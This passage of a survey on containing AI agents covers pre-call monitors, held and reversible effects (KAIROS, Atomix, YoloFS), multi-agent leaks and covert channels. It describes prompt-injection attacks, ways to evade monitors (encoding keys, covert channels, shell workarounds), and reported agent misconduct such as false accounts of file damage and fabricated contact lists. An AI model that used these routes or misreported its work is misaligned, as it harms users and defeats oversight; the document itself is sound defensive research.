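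With numbers like these, software has to do the first sorting. It can group alerts by task and attach the path, because the email in the bank example looks ordinary without it. A language model could then rank the groups, but it shouldn't be able to dismiss any, because the path may contain text written by an attacker. The highest-ranked groups should go to someone who knows what the agent was supposed to do and has the authority to stop it.

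### Effects that cannot be undone

Critics can object that monitoring comes too late when an effect can't be undone, as when a password leaks. This is a serious problem for monitors that read logs after the event, and a company that uses somebody else's agent service may have no other kind. Google Cloud's service reports in near-real time, but the process that observes the agent's programs can take up to a minute to start, and an agent can send a lot of data in that time.

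The objection is weaker against a monitor that checks each call before it runs. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes one that suspends the call, works out the state it would lead to and blocks it if that state violates the policy. Tallam argues that the moment an action commits is the last chance to stop it without repairing its effects.

Kekatos and colleagues measured how early a warning would come. They replayed 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks through five general rules, which require approval before risky actions such as payments and deletions:

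- In 52.4 per cent of attacks, a rule flagged something before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier.
- In 17.7 per cent, the first warning came at the harmful call itself, which is still early enough if the monitor can block it.
- In 29.9 per cent, no rule raised a warning.

Most of the warnings would therefore have come in time, but the same rules also flagged 29.3 per cent of ordinary runs, partly because the benchmark's recordings contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky action. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing runs for human review, but not for automatic blocking.

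An irreversible port therefore needs a narrow rule that is accurate enough to block calls automatically, while broader signals can go to people. In the illustrative register, web requests are an irreversible port. If the coding agent opens a bug report that contains customer data, the proxy could refuse all further web requests until the harness has cleared the agent's context. The agent would lose access to online documentation for the rest of that task, but it could still edit the code and run the tests.

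## The view that effects should be held or undone

Most of the monitors described so far decide whether to allow a step when the agent proposes it, but the evidence about that step often arrives later. Suppose an agent is following a guide to set up a code repository, and one step is to install a script that runs before every commit. Many projects use such scripts to check their code, but an attacker could use one to steal passwords. A monitor that can only allow or block the installation has to break some legitimate setups or let some attacks through.

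Some researchers therefore want a system that holds an effect back, or keeps the means to undo it, while the agent keeps working. The decision can then wait until just before the effect becomes irreversible, by which time the script may have run. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) also argues that if agents mostly do what their users want, checking a batch of work at the end takes less effort than stopping at every step.

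### Kinds of effect and of rollback

How long a decision can wait depends on the effect. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) divides operations into read-only, reversible, compensatable and irreversible. The table applies these categories to an agent that books a holiday. The example comes from *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), with a price search added for the first row.

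| Kind of effect | Example | What can still happen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Looking up flight prices | There is nothing to undo |
| Reversible | Reserving a refundable flight | The agent cancels and gets all the money back |
| Compensatable | Reserving a hotel room that has a cancellation fee | The agent cancels, but the traveller pays the fee |
| Irreversible | Emailing a confirmation | The agent can only send a correction |

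Whether an action is reversible can depend on the circumstances. Overwriting a file, for example, is reversible only if somebody saved the old version.

Rollback also comes in several kinds. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, distinguish three:

- Internal-state rollback changes what the agent itself has stored, for example by removing a false note from its memory.
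- Workflow rollback compensates for the finished steps of a task that failed partway, for example by cancelling the flight and hotel when there is no rental car.
- External-effect rollback undoes something already completed in the outside world, such as a payment.

An agent's internal state is the easiest to restore. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a system can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but whether changes in the world can be undone depends on the actions that made them.

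Restoring only the agent can cause further harm, because the agent loses its record of what it has done. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an experiment with Claude Code, running on the Qwen3-32B model, in which a checkpoint saved the agent's state shortly before an irreversible action. After the action, a crash made the framework restore the checkpoint. The agent repeated the action in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. An attacker who runs a service that the agent uses could cause such crashes deliberately and collect a payment each time. The agent gives the repeated payment a new reference number, so the payment service would probably not recognise it as a duplicate.

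An agent can also repeat a payment without any rollback. Wang notes that if the service's reply gets lost, the agent sees the same timeout whether or not the payment went through, so it cannot work out which happened by reasoning alone. The service can solve this by letting the agent look up the payment's status, or by accepting a key that makes a second request harmless. In Wang's tests with three families of models, interfaces with such features reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points.

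### How KAIROS defers a decision

KAIROS runs an unmodified agent in a small virtual machine and puts a monitor outside it, on the host computer. Three channels connect the agent to the outside. The file channel leads to the user's project folder, and the network channel leads to everyone else. The control channel brings in the user's task and returns the agent's answer. The monitor records whatever crosses a channel as an event:

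e = (ch, dir, op, obj, v)

- **ch** is the channel.
- **dir** is the direction, in or out.
- **op** is the operation, such as writing a file.
- **obj** is the outside source or target, such as a file path or a web address.
- **v** is the content.

As with checks in the kernel, it makes no difference whether an event comes from a tool call or a script. For each outgoing effect, the monitor looks at all the events so far and makes one of three decisions:

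1. It refuses the effect if one of the operator's rules forbids it, such as a rule against deleting a repository's history.
2. It releases the effect if the policy can vouch for it. The values that steer the effect, such as a recipient or a command, must come from a trusted source, and the destination must have clearance for any sensitive data.
3. It defers every other effect.

For example, the monitor lets a request that carries only public data go out immediately if the user's task named the address, but defers it if the address came from an email.

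KAIROS holds deferred effects differently depending on the channel. It stages file changes by applying them to a copy that only the agent sees, leaving the real folder unchanged. It stalls outgoing requests that would change something, such as posting a message, by holding them at a proxy and giving the agent a stand-in reply so that it can continue. It cannot hold a request to fetch a web page this way, because the agent needs the actual page. The monitor has to decide whether to allow that request before sending it.

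After KAIROS defers an effect, later work may depend on it, so the monitor holds later effects in the same batch. It has to settle the batch when the task ends, when another effect needs holding, or when content based on a stand-in reply is about to leave the machine. The prototype can keep only one batch open at a time.

A judge, which Hempel and colleagues call the decision oracle, then releases or refuses each deferred effect. The judge can be a person, but by default it is a second language model without tools. It receives the user's task, the policy, the sequence of events and the origin of each value in the deferred effects. It can release only what the policy deferred, and it cannot overturn a refusal. The monitor treats an unreadable answer or a failed call to the judge as a refusal.

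The script from the start of this section is Hempel and colleagues' own example, and it goes through KAIROS as follows:

1. An agent is setting up a repository for Alice. It reads a guide by Eve, an attacker, which tells it to install a pre-commit hook, a script that Git runs before each commit.
2. The agent writes the hook. No rule forbids hooks, but this one comes from an untrusted source, so KAIROS defers the write and stages the file.
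3. The agent continues with its work and makes a commit, which runs the staged hook.
4. The hook tries to send Alice's private key to an outside address, and the policy refuses the request.
5. The judge sees the attempted theft in the record and discards the hook.

The hook never reaches Alice's real folder. A monitor that allowed the write and then blocked the theft would have left the hook in place to run again at the next commit. But the example works only because the hook attempts the theft before the batch closes. If Eve had written it to wait a week, the script would have looked harmless to the judge.

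Holding effects in this way adds about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each request, far less than a model takes to respond. KAIROS also reduced the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo from 47.0 to 2.7 per cent, although that test used simulated tools instead of the virtual machine.

KAIROS does not roll back the agent's memory because it has no access to the agent's internals. After the judge refuses an email, the agent's context may still contain a stand-in reply implying that the email was sent. The monitor therefore tells the agent which effects it withheld and that the rest of the task still stands. An agent that overlooks this notice could tell its user that it had sent the email.

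Hempel and colleagues guarantee that no effect leaves before the monitor releases it, even if the agent is hostile, provided that the three channels are the only ways out. The monitor could still release the wrong effects. It traces where a value came from by matching text, so an agent could get a private key past the check for sensitive data by encoding it first. The judge also has to read text that an attacker may have written. In a test with an attacker who adapted to the defence, the attacks that still worked were on tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the judge mistook the attacker's instructions in it for the user's own.

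### Preparing to undo a tool call

KAIROS can discard a staged file, but it cannot cancel a hotel booking. Cancelling a booking requires knowledge of the particular tool, and often preparation. *CoAgent* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating several agents, gives the example of a command that deletes a database. Once the command has run, nothing remains to rebuild the data from. Every tool in CoAgent therefore has three parts. The first saves what an undo would need, in this case a copy of the tables and their contents. The second carries out the action, and the third can reverse it.

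Even a prepared undo can be incomplete or remove too much. Waghmare and Sufi tested the recovery methods for several real tools and found that the documented way to undo a Git commit did not restore a merge that had been in progress. Undoing a database change could erase someone else's later work, as restoring files can.

Atomix, built by Mohammadi and colleagues, combines undoing with holding. It groups related actions into a transaction so that, as far as possible, either all of them take effect or none do. The holiday agent makes its flight, hotel and car reservations immediately and gets real confirmations. Its email waits in a queue, and the agent receives a message saying so. If everything succeeds and all earlier work on the same bookings is finished, Atomix sends the email. If the flight reservation fails, Atomix discards the email and cancels the other reservations, starting with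 the most recent.

In a test of this queue, Atomix held back all 500 emails that should not have gone out and sent all 500 that should. The result depends on correct labels, because a tool wrongly marked as reversible takes effect immediately. Atomix also cannot hide a reservation from the hotel before cancelling it. If a transaction ends with two emails, the first can go out before the second fails.

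Mohammadi and colleagues also made tool calls fail at random during customer-service tasks. With a failure rate of 30 per cent, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes. A system that restored checkpoints and replayed the work completed 16, and no other system completed more than 7 per cent. Checkpoints therefore seem to be about as good as Atomix for recovering from faults, but they cannot recall an email that has already been sent.

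Atomix determines when an email can be sent but not whether it should be, although a developer can add a check of its content before release. *Cordon* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes such a check part of the design. It keeps local changes in a separate copy and outgoing actions in an outbox, then examines how data moved through the whole task before applying or sending anything. If an agent had copied customer records into a report and addressed the report to a supplier, the report would still be in the outbox when Cordon checked it, so the path rules of the previous section could be applied before the harm occurred.

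### YoloFS and the 290 reports of misused files

Undoing is most practical for files, and there is good evidence that coding agents need it. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, leaving out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database.

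The 290 reports concern 13 harnesses. Zhong and colleagues classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They developed their categories by hand from 100 reports, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its labels.

For the 207 incidents and attacks, they examined what happened and whether anyone could repair it. The percentages leave out reports that did not give the relevant detail:

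- Agents overwrote or corrupted files in 44 per cent of cases, deleted them in 39 per cent and leaked secrets in 17 per cent.
- In 42 per cent, the harm reached beyond the project that the agent was working on.
- In 68 per cent, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. In 21 per cent it acknowledged the harm, and in 11 per cent it gave a false account.
- In 40 per cent, some or all of the loss was permanent. Another 29 per cent took the user considerable effort to repair, and 31 per cent were easy to fix.

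People are unlikely to post about a file they restored in a minute, so permanent losses are probably less common than these figures suggest. But the reports show that an agent's own account of its work is a poor way to find out about damage.

Weak controls in the harness contributed to the problem in 218 of the 290 reports, the model's mistakes in 168 and the user's approvals in 105, with some overlap. In 77 reports, an agent could use the shell to get around a rule on the file tools. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, which users call "YOLO mode". Many did so because they were tired of answering prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to their files.

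YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built in response, sits on top of the computer's ordinary one and covers every file the agent can access. It stages the agent's changes until the user commits or discards them, and the agent cannot commit them itself. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command changed. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot and then undo that return, because YoloFS keeps the abandoned versions.

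Staging cannot help once an agent has read a secret, so YoloFS controls reading through what Zhong and colleagues call progressive permission. The user does not have to write a full set of rules in advance. When a command tries to open a file that no rule covers, YoloFS pauses the command and asks the user, who can answer for that one request or set a rule for that path. If the user does not respond in time, YoloFS denies access.

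Suppose an agent builds a project that includes a malicious package. The build command runs without a prompt. When the package tries to read the user's SSH key, which gives access to other computers, YoloFS prompts the user about that file, and the user refuses. YoloFS then shows the agent the refused access and the files that the build changed. The agent returns to the snapshot from before the build and tries a different package.

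Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Code with and without YoloFS. In 11 tasks, a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a code checker deleted source files. Another 112 tasks were ordinary file operations.

| | With YoloFS | Without YoloFS |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with hidden damage (of 11) | Agent undid the damage in 8; changes in the other 3 stayed staged | Damage in 10; agent asked the user first in 1 |
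| Ordinary tasks completed | 99% | 98% |
| User decisions per ordinary task | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The list of changed files was enough to alert the agent in most cases, even though nobody had told it to look for damage. In one of the three cases it accepted, a script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent treated as normal behaviour. The user could still have rejected the deletion during the final review, but only if they noticed it. The test projects had at most 41 lines of code, and a deletion would be much easier to miss among hundreds of changed files.

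YoloFS adds little delay. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, it was about as fast as the ordinary file system, except for an extra 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files.

The main gap in staging files is that it does not cover network requests. An agent can email a report or upload code while the files are still staged, and discarding the files afterwards does not retrieve the copies already sent. A team that relies on staging also needs to hold outgoing requests, as KAIROS does.

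### Messages, payments and secrets

When an irreversible effect is held, a person or program still has to decide whether to release it, and releasing a harmful effect does as much damage as never having held it. Many tools have irreversible effects. In the draft ratings by Waghmare and Sufi, 203 of the 536 tools can change something, and 115 of those make changes that can't be undone. These counts don't measure how often agents use each tool, but a team cannot treat irreversible effects as rare exceptions.

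Some effects cannot be held until the end of a task. An agent that negotiates a price by email needs the supplier's reply before it can write its next message. Each message therefore needs a decision when the agent writes it, with only the evidence available then. The five-minute delay on messages in the illustrative register is a compromise that gives people a chance to cancel without holding up the work for long.

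There is still little research on undoing outside effects. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory or other stored state, and found that 269 deal with retrieving what an agent has stored but only 27 offer any kind of rollback. Those 27 include all three kinds of rollback, so even fewer can undo outside effects. None of the works reports how often recovery succeeds after something has gone wrong, or what resources it takes. The survey does not try to cover every work on agents, and interest is growing, with the share of works that offer rollback rising from zero before 2025 to 9.5 per cent in 2026.

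### Reversal as a shared service

An agent's owner usually can't reverse a payment alone, because the bank or the recipient has to cooperate. Banks already cancel fraudulent card payments, and social networks take down posts. Other services could offer similar ways to undo what agents do. If a malicious prompt were spreading from agent to agent, the company that runs their messaging service could withdraw it before more agents read it. Two firms could also agree that a deal between their agents is void if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other.

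The companies that would have to provide these services may not want to, because somebody has to examine each request and a shop that does not know which orders will stand has trouble planning its stock. Governments may therefore have to require some forms of reversal, as US law does by letting consumers dispute fraudulent card charges.

Easy reversal could also make people careless, a problem economists call moral hazard. If a user can return anything an agent buys, the user has less reason to set a spending limit or read the orders, and the shop bears the cost. Developers would also have less reason to build good checks. Insurers deal with this by charging a premium and leaving the customer to pay part of each loss. A reversal service could do the same, or accept only agents with a good record.

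## The view that permissions understate what an agent can bring about

Holding and undoing effects both start from something one agent has done, but an agent can also cause harm through others. It can ask another agent to act, persuade a person to approve a request, or edit a file that an automated job will later run. The effect then leaves through another party's port, under that party's permissions, so a register that covers one agent at a time does not list it.

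Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, names two ways permissions understate an agent's reach. One is gatekeeping, where an agent can approve access to data it cannot open itself. A reviewer checking which agents have access to salary records would miss an agent that only approves requests to see them. The other is composition, where an agent's reach depends partly on the permissions of other agents it can influence.

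An agent can influence others without sending them a message, and can do so with a permission that would look harmless in any register, such as permission to create an empty file. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up a list of 93 contacts that o3 had invented. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, without pointing out that there was no list. Other agents that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

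### The theory of least autonomy

Parisel's theory starts from two kinds of "meetings". In a resource meeting, one agent can write something that another can read, so influence runs from the writer to the reader. In a communication meeting, two agents can contact each other directly, and Parisel assumes that influence runs both ways.

This assumption applies even to one-way delegation, in which one agent only hands out tasks and another only carries them out. The delegating agent still reads the result. If the other agent has read a web page with planted instructions, the result can carry those instructions back to the delegating agent, which probably has more permissions. Parisel also mentions files and tool outputs as routes back.

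Because agents in a company meet constantly, the theory weighs each meeting by how far apart the agents' actions are. It arranges the company's resources in a tree of divisions, departments and teams, and defines the distance between two actions as:

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

- **D** is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole company as 0.
- **F** is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources.

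Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero. In Parisel's worked example, the distance is about 0.014 between two sensitive resources in one finance team and 0.219 between finance and engineering.

For a resource meeting, the influence of agent U on agent V is the largest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read. For a communication meeting, it is the largest distance between any action of U and any action of V. The security team chooses a threshold, θ, and draws an arrow from U to V if they meet and the influence is at least θ. An agent's effective autonomy is everything it is permitted to do, plus everything permitted to the agents it can reach by following the arrows.

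A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- No agent's effective autonomy includes two actions further apart than a set budget.
- The company's policy explicitly allows every arrow.
- No group of agents passes a test for "collusion".

Agents can meet the collusion test without intending to collude. A group meets it if one agent can approve another's access and at least one of the two can influence the other. A group also meets it if one agent can influence another and together they can reach two domains that the policy keeps separate.

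In one of Parisel's examples, an agent writes evidence into a review queue. A second agent reads the queue and decides whether to release something to the first agent, so the first agent can shape the evidence for its own approval. Each agent's reach spans 0.219, well within the budget of 0.5, so checking each agent separately against the budget would not reveal the problem.

The main formal result is that a collusion finding persists when the threshold θ falls or the group grows, because lowering θ can only add arrows and a larger group still contains the original pair. Adding a supervising agent therefore doesn't remove the finding. The team has to change the permissions or the workflow, since raising the threshold might remove the finding but wouldn't change the agents.

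Parisel has not tested the theory on a real company. The theory also ignores the order of events and assumes that an agent might use everything within its reach. As a result, many of its findings will describe leaks that could never happen. The findings are better suited to choosing configurations for review than to blocking actions automatically.

### Three agents and a payroll leak

Suppose a company has three agents, each with its own register:

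| Agent | Reads | Writes | Why the register looks safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll agent | Payroll database | Reports in a staff folder | Cannot send anything outside the company |
| Wiki agent | Staff folder | Internal wiki | Cannot open the payroll database |
| Publishing agent | Internal wiki | Public website | Cannot open the database or the folder |

Joining the rows where one agent writes what another reads gives a reachability graph, here with a single path:

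payroll database → payroll agent → staff folder → wiki agent → internal wiki → publishing agent → public website

If a report lists salaries by name, the wiki agent may copy the table onto a team's page, and the publishing agent may publish that page on the website. This can happen without an attacker and without any agent breaking the rules. The rows for the payroll database and the website don't refer to each other.

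If the company's policy separates payroll from the public website, Parisel's test can detect this path only if the threshold is low enough. The wiki is the only resource that the wiki agent writes and the publishing agent reads, so the distance between those actions is zero. With the threshold of 0.219 from Parisel's example, the graph would have no arrow between the two agents, and the test would miss the leak. Parisel leaves what happens at a single shared resource to local controls. A company with only a few agents can set the threshold to zero, so that the graph has an arrow wherever two agents' actions meet, even at a single resource.

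The company can cut the path at several points. The costs below are made up, and count the time people would spend each month on work the agents could no longer do:

| Added constraint | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Payroll agent cannot read the database | All of the agent's work |
| Payroll reports go to a folder that the wiki agent cannot read | 40 minutes to update four headcount figures |
| Wiki agent cannot edit the wiki | 50 hours for 600 edits |
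| Publishing agent reads only a public section of the wiki, which only people can edit | 400 minutes to copy 80 pages |

Moving the payroll reports disrupts the agents' work far less than the other options. The wiki agent keeps all its other sources, and the other two agents work as before.

Suppose the wiki agent can also message the payroll agent to check facts, which saves staff 500 minutes a month. Moving the reports would leave this second route open, and closing both routes would add 540 minutes a month to staff's work. Cutting off the public section of the wiki would add 400, so it is now the least time-consuming way to stop the leak. It would also stop leaks from any other agent that writes to the wiki, although a person could still copy across a page that contains a salary.

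The graph should include people and automated jobs as well as agents. If a nightly job copied the whole wiki to a supplier's website, restricting the publishing agent would not stop the copying.

Some harms require two capabilities at once. A graph that links capabilities in pairs cannot represent such a harm as a path, because neither capability leads to it by itself. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can reach a forbidden capability together even if neither could reach it alone. The proof's counterexample has only three capabilities, but it is enough to show that approving agents one at a time cannot guarantee a safe system. *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026) gives the example of a telecoms company whose billing agent and payment agent are each safe but become unsafe when combined.

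### Links that cross an organisation's boundary

The company in the payroll example can choose any of these cuts because it controls all three agents and everything between them. Reid and colleagues use "link" for any channel through which one agent affects another, and "substrate" for the shared medium that makes the link possible, such as a network, a communication protocol or a file system. The staff folder, for instance, links the payroll agent to the wiki agent, and the company's file system is the substrate.

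The available controls depend on who governs the agents at each end of a link:

| Who governs the agents | Payroll example | Available controls |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The company runs all three agents | It can change any permission, combine all the logs, test the agents together and shut any of them down |
| Several organisations with shared rules | A contractor runs the wiki agent | Each controls its own agents; a contract or shared platform can add common message formats, joint tests, shared logs and cancellation periods |
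| No common authority | Strangers' agents read the public website and send enquiries | The company can restrict its own agents and distrust whatever they receive, or join voluntary standards for identifying agents |

Once a link crosses the boundary, the company cannot inspect the other organisation's agent, and the company's own logs cover only part of what happened. It cannot retrieve data or cancel a deal without the other side's cooperation. If it cannot arrange a joint test, it has to build stand-ins for the other organisation's agents and hope they behave similarly.

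A link across the boundary can also form without anyone planning it. A customer-service system designed for people may start receiving requests from customers' agents. Reid and colleagues also describe a demonstration by Zenity Labs, a security company, in which a prompt injection made an OpenClaw agent set up a new chat connection. The agent then accepted messages from an attacker's bot on Telegram, a public messaging service.

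### Narrowing permissions at each delegation

Supporters of permissions can reply that an agent should never be able to pass on more authority than it has, a rule that AgentCap's tokens already follow. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) defines authority as a set of permitted effects for one task, such as disclosing a particular summary to a particular person. Each delegation can only remove effects or add conditions. Wei and Xiong prove that no agent in the chain can cause an effect outside the original grant, provided every effect passes a check and the system correctly describes what each call can do.

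In one example, an assistant has permission to prepare an expense summary and send it to the user's manager. It asks another agent to review the summary and gives that agent permission only to read it. The reviewing agent cannot send the summary to anyone, even if it is persuaded to try.

In *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), a sub-agent also inherits every forbidden combination of actions. It gets only the resources, actions and types of data that both its parent and its own role allow. Whatever its parent has already used counts against its budget, so delegating a task does not reset the limits. In 99 test scenarios with chains of two to eight delegations, the system made the expected decision every time.

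To enforce such a chain, the gateway has to check all of it. Suresh and Gao start with the token the last agent presents and work back to the original, checking at each step that the signature is valid, the authority has not grown and nobody has revoked the token.

Authority also has to end when the task does. Reid and colleagues warn that sub-agents can keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. They recommend passing the shutdown signal on to every sub-agent and giving each one a time limit in case the signal fails.

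Narrowing works well when authority passes down a chain, but it cannot enforce a limit that several agents share, as the coding agent and its sub-agents do in the illustrative register. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that narrowing alone cannot determine which of two agents may use the last unit. Wei and Xiong solve this with a shared ledger that reserves each use in advance, as ToolFence's gateway does for one agent. This works only if every agent's operator uses the ledger.

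Narrowing also doesn't prevent the payroll leak, because none of the three agents delegated anything. Each got its permissions separately, and they were connected through a folder and a wiki. Muruaga's forbidden combinations could stop one chain of agents from reading confidential data and then sending it outside, but the system, like Dogwood, keeps a separate history for each session. Muruaga designed 24 attack variants against it, and it allowed only one, which split the reading and the sending between two sessions, much as the payroll leak does.

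The list of forbidden combinations also has to be complete. On one benchmark, the full list stopped all 544 data-theft attacks, but with one pair missing, 39.9 per cent of them succeeded.

### Labels that travel with the data

Labelling data with its origin is a better defence against the payroll leak, because the label can follow the data between agents that never delegate to each other. *SafeFlow* (2026) tracks labels through messages and retrieval between agents, as ActPlane and Tether do for files, and checks them before an outgoing action takes effect. A model cannot remove a label by explaining why the data is harmless. In the payroll example, the salary table would keep its label in the folder and on the wiki, and a gateway would block the page from being published.

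This depends on every system along the path preserving the label. Wei and Xiong prove that a chain of checks enforces all the intended restrictions if labels and rules keep their meaning each time they pass from one system to the next. If a restriction is lost, the next check allows more than it should. Neither MCP nor A2A, a protocol through which agents pass tasks to each other, has standard fields for this information. Wei and Xiong propose adding at least four: the label, a hash of the rules that apply, the version of the grant, and a sequence number to detect replayed messages.

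Without those fields, a cautious recipient must assume that unlabelled data carries every label it could have picked up. This is safe but blocks a lot of harmless work. Labels can also build up within one company, as they do in ActPlane, until the publishing agent can publish almost nothing. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion.

Other operators may not maintain labels for somebody else's data. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 measurement in which about 41 per cent of 7,973 working MCP servers on the internet offered tools without any authentication. An operator who doesn't check who is calling probably won't maintain the labels either.

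If a contractor ran the wiki agent and dropped the labels, the company could still protect its payroll data without the contractor's help. It would own the staff folder and the publishing agent, so it could move the reports or restrict what that agent reads.

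## Can the list of ports be complete? Theory and path counts

The company in the payroll example could stop the leak because every folder and website on the path was listed in somebody's register. Moving the reports would not have closed a route that nobody had listed. The designs in earlier sections, such as Khan's gate, have the same weakness.

Whether anyone can know that there are no other routes is a much older dispute than AI agents.

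### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The customer wants the program's results but does not want the program to pass the data to its owner. If the program gives wrong answers, the customer at least has evidence of that, but a leak usually leaves no sign. Lampson sorted the ways out into three kinds:

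- **Storage channels:** anything the program can write and an outsider can read, such as a file. A less obvious example is a file lock, because an outsider can test whether the file is in use.
- **Legitimate channels:** outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services, which its owner has to see.
- **Covert channels:** things never meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on the speed of the computer.

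Agents have all three kinds of channel. A shared folder is a storage channel and an email is a legitimate one. If an agent hides a secret in the wording of a permitted email, the register already lists the port, but the constraint on it is too weak. Lampson thought that a suitably restricted bill could carry as little as a few bits or tens of bits. An email to a customer can't be restricted that tightly and still be useful. A register is incomplete if it leaves out a covert channel, or a storage channel that nobody thought of.

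Lampson called the number of channels through an operating system "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", so a designer would have to list them all and block each one. But he doubted there was any rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner thought in a 1975 comment on the problem that identifying all the objects that can hold data was difficult but possible.

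### Why some capacity remains

Covert channels are harder to remove because programs that share a processor or a disk slow each other down. One program can send a signal by varying how much it uses, and another can receive it by measuring changes in its own speed. The signal is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that with a suitable code, any nonzero effect is enough to get a message through.

*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes a covert channel as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so there is often no fault to repair. One way to remove the effect would be to give every program a fixed share of the machine, but this wastes whatever capacity a program doesn't need. Lecture slides from Portland State University (2007) note that the more efficiently a system shares its resources, the greater the risk of covert channels. They also quote Lipner's conclusion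 that closing these channels seems to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

Lampson's simplest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program from calling any other program. He considered it quite impractical because it must forbid even harmless-looking requests to the operating system, since these can leak information. His less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

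That rate is easy to estimate roughly. If an outsider can observe *r* choices per second, each with *n* distinguishable options, the channel can carry at most this many bits per second:

C = r × log₂(n)

If an outsider can observe one choice among eight options every ten seconds, each choice carries three bits and the capacity is 0.3 bits per second. If the operator cuts this to one choice between two options every minute, the capacity falls to one bit per minute. The table shows how long it would take at each rate to leak a 40-character key, at six bits per character, and a one-megabyte customer file.

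| Capacity | Key (240 bits) | Customer file (8 million bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 bits per second | 13 minutes | 309 days |
| 1 bit per minute | 4 hours | 15 years |

Limiting the rate therefore protects the file well but only delays the loss of the key. It is safer to keep the agent from reading short secrets at all, as in the illustrative register, which allows no keys on disk.

A longer task can leak more. At three bits per choice, a task with 20 observable choices could leak 60 bits, a quarter of the key. An agent with long-term memory could continue leaking the key in the next task, which is one reason Lampson required a confined program to keep nothing between calls.

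*AgenticOS* applies this approach to agents. It would send outside requests in fixed time windows, pad outputs to fixed sizes and restrict the most sensitive outputs to templates. These measures reduce how often an outsider can observe the agent's choices, or how many options the agent has. An agent can still signal through timing, length, word choice or whether it makes a call at all. The design is meant only to make these channels slow enough to monitor.

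### What recent proofs assume

Several recent papers prove that an agent cannot break certain rules even if an attacker controls it completely. Each proof starts from an assumption about how the agent can affect things outside itself.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) covers agents that test websites for security flaws. Such an agent must be able to attack the client's site but nobody else's. In the paper's example, the contract allows two kinds of web request to the client's domain, with a limit of 10,000 requests, and allows reports to go only to the client's dashboard. A monitor checks every effect against the contract before it happens.

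They prove that whatever the agent attempts, the effects that the monitor lets through satisfy the contract. At the start there are no effects, so the contract holds. The monitor then lets an effect through only if the contract would still hold, so it holds after every step. Lean, the proof checker that Tether's designers also used, has verified the proof.

Most of the difficulty is in David and colleagues' Effect Observability Assumption. It states that every effect belongs to one of three classes (network, files and running programs) and that the monitor detects each one before it happens. The proof does not show that this is true for any real system, so whoever deploys the agent has to ensure that it is.

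Hidden content is also out of scope. The monitor records a network request's destination, method and size, but not its content or the part of the page address after the site's name. Two requests of the same size to a permitted site can therefore look identical even if one contains a stolen password. Timing is out of scope too, because the contract has no rules about delays between events.

David and colleagues show that no program can correctly decide in advance, for every possible tool an agent might acquire while it works, whether the tool will ever attempt a forbidden effect. A tool could run some other program and attempt the effect only if that program finishes, and no general method can predict whether a program will finish. A monitor that checks effects as they happen doesn't need this prediction, but the tool must run in a sandbox with no way around the monitor.

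In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) require the agent to supply, with every tool call, a mathematical proof that the call keeps to the agreed terms. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent, which may commit at most €2,000 and may send a passport only to the consulate.

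The guarantee covers every agent, including a malicious one, but it assumes the agent is isolated, meaning it has no way to affect anything relevant except through calls that the Airlock runs. Under that assumption, anything that can happen while a tool runs could also have happened with the agent absent. Developers can therefore verify a tool once and use it with any agent.

The payment tool is an example of what can go wrong without isolation. The Airlock records each payment in a ledger before making it, and the agent's proofs are about the ledger's total. If the agent could also pay directly from the account, the family could spend €3,000 and go over budget while the ledger's total stayed at €900 and every proof remained correct.

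The developers could instead assume that the agent might do anything its direct access allows. But if that includes overspending at any moment, no call can be proved safe, so the Airlock refuses them all. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that isolation is sufficient but not necessary. An agent may keep direct access to something if the contract already accounts for the worst it can do there. For instance, it could hold a €50 prepaid card if the contract counted the €50 as spent.

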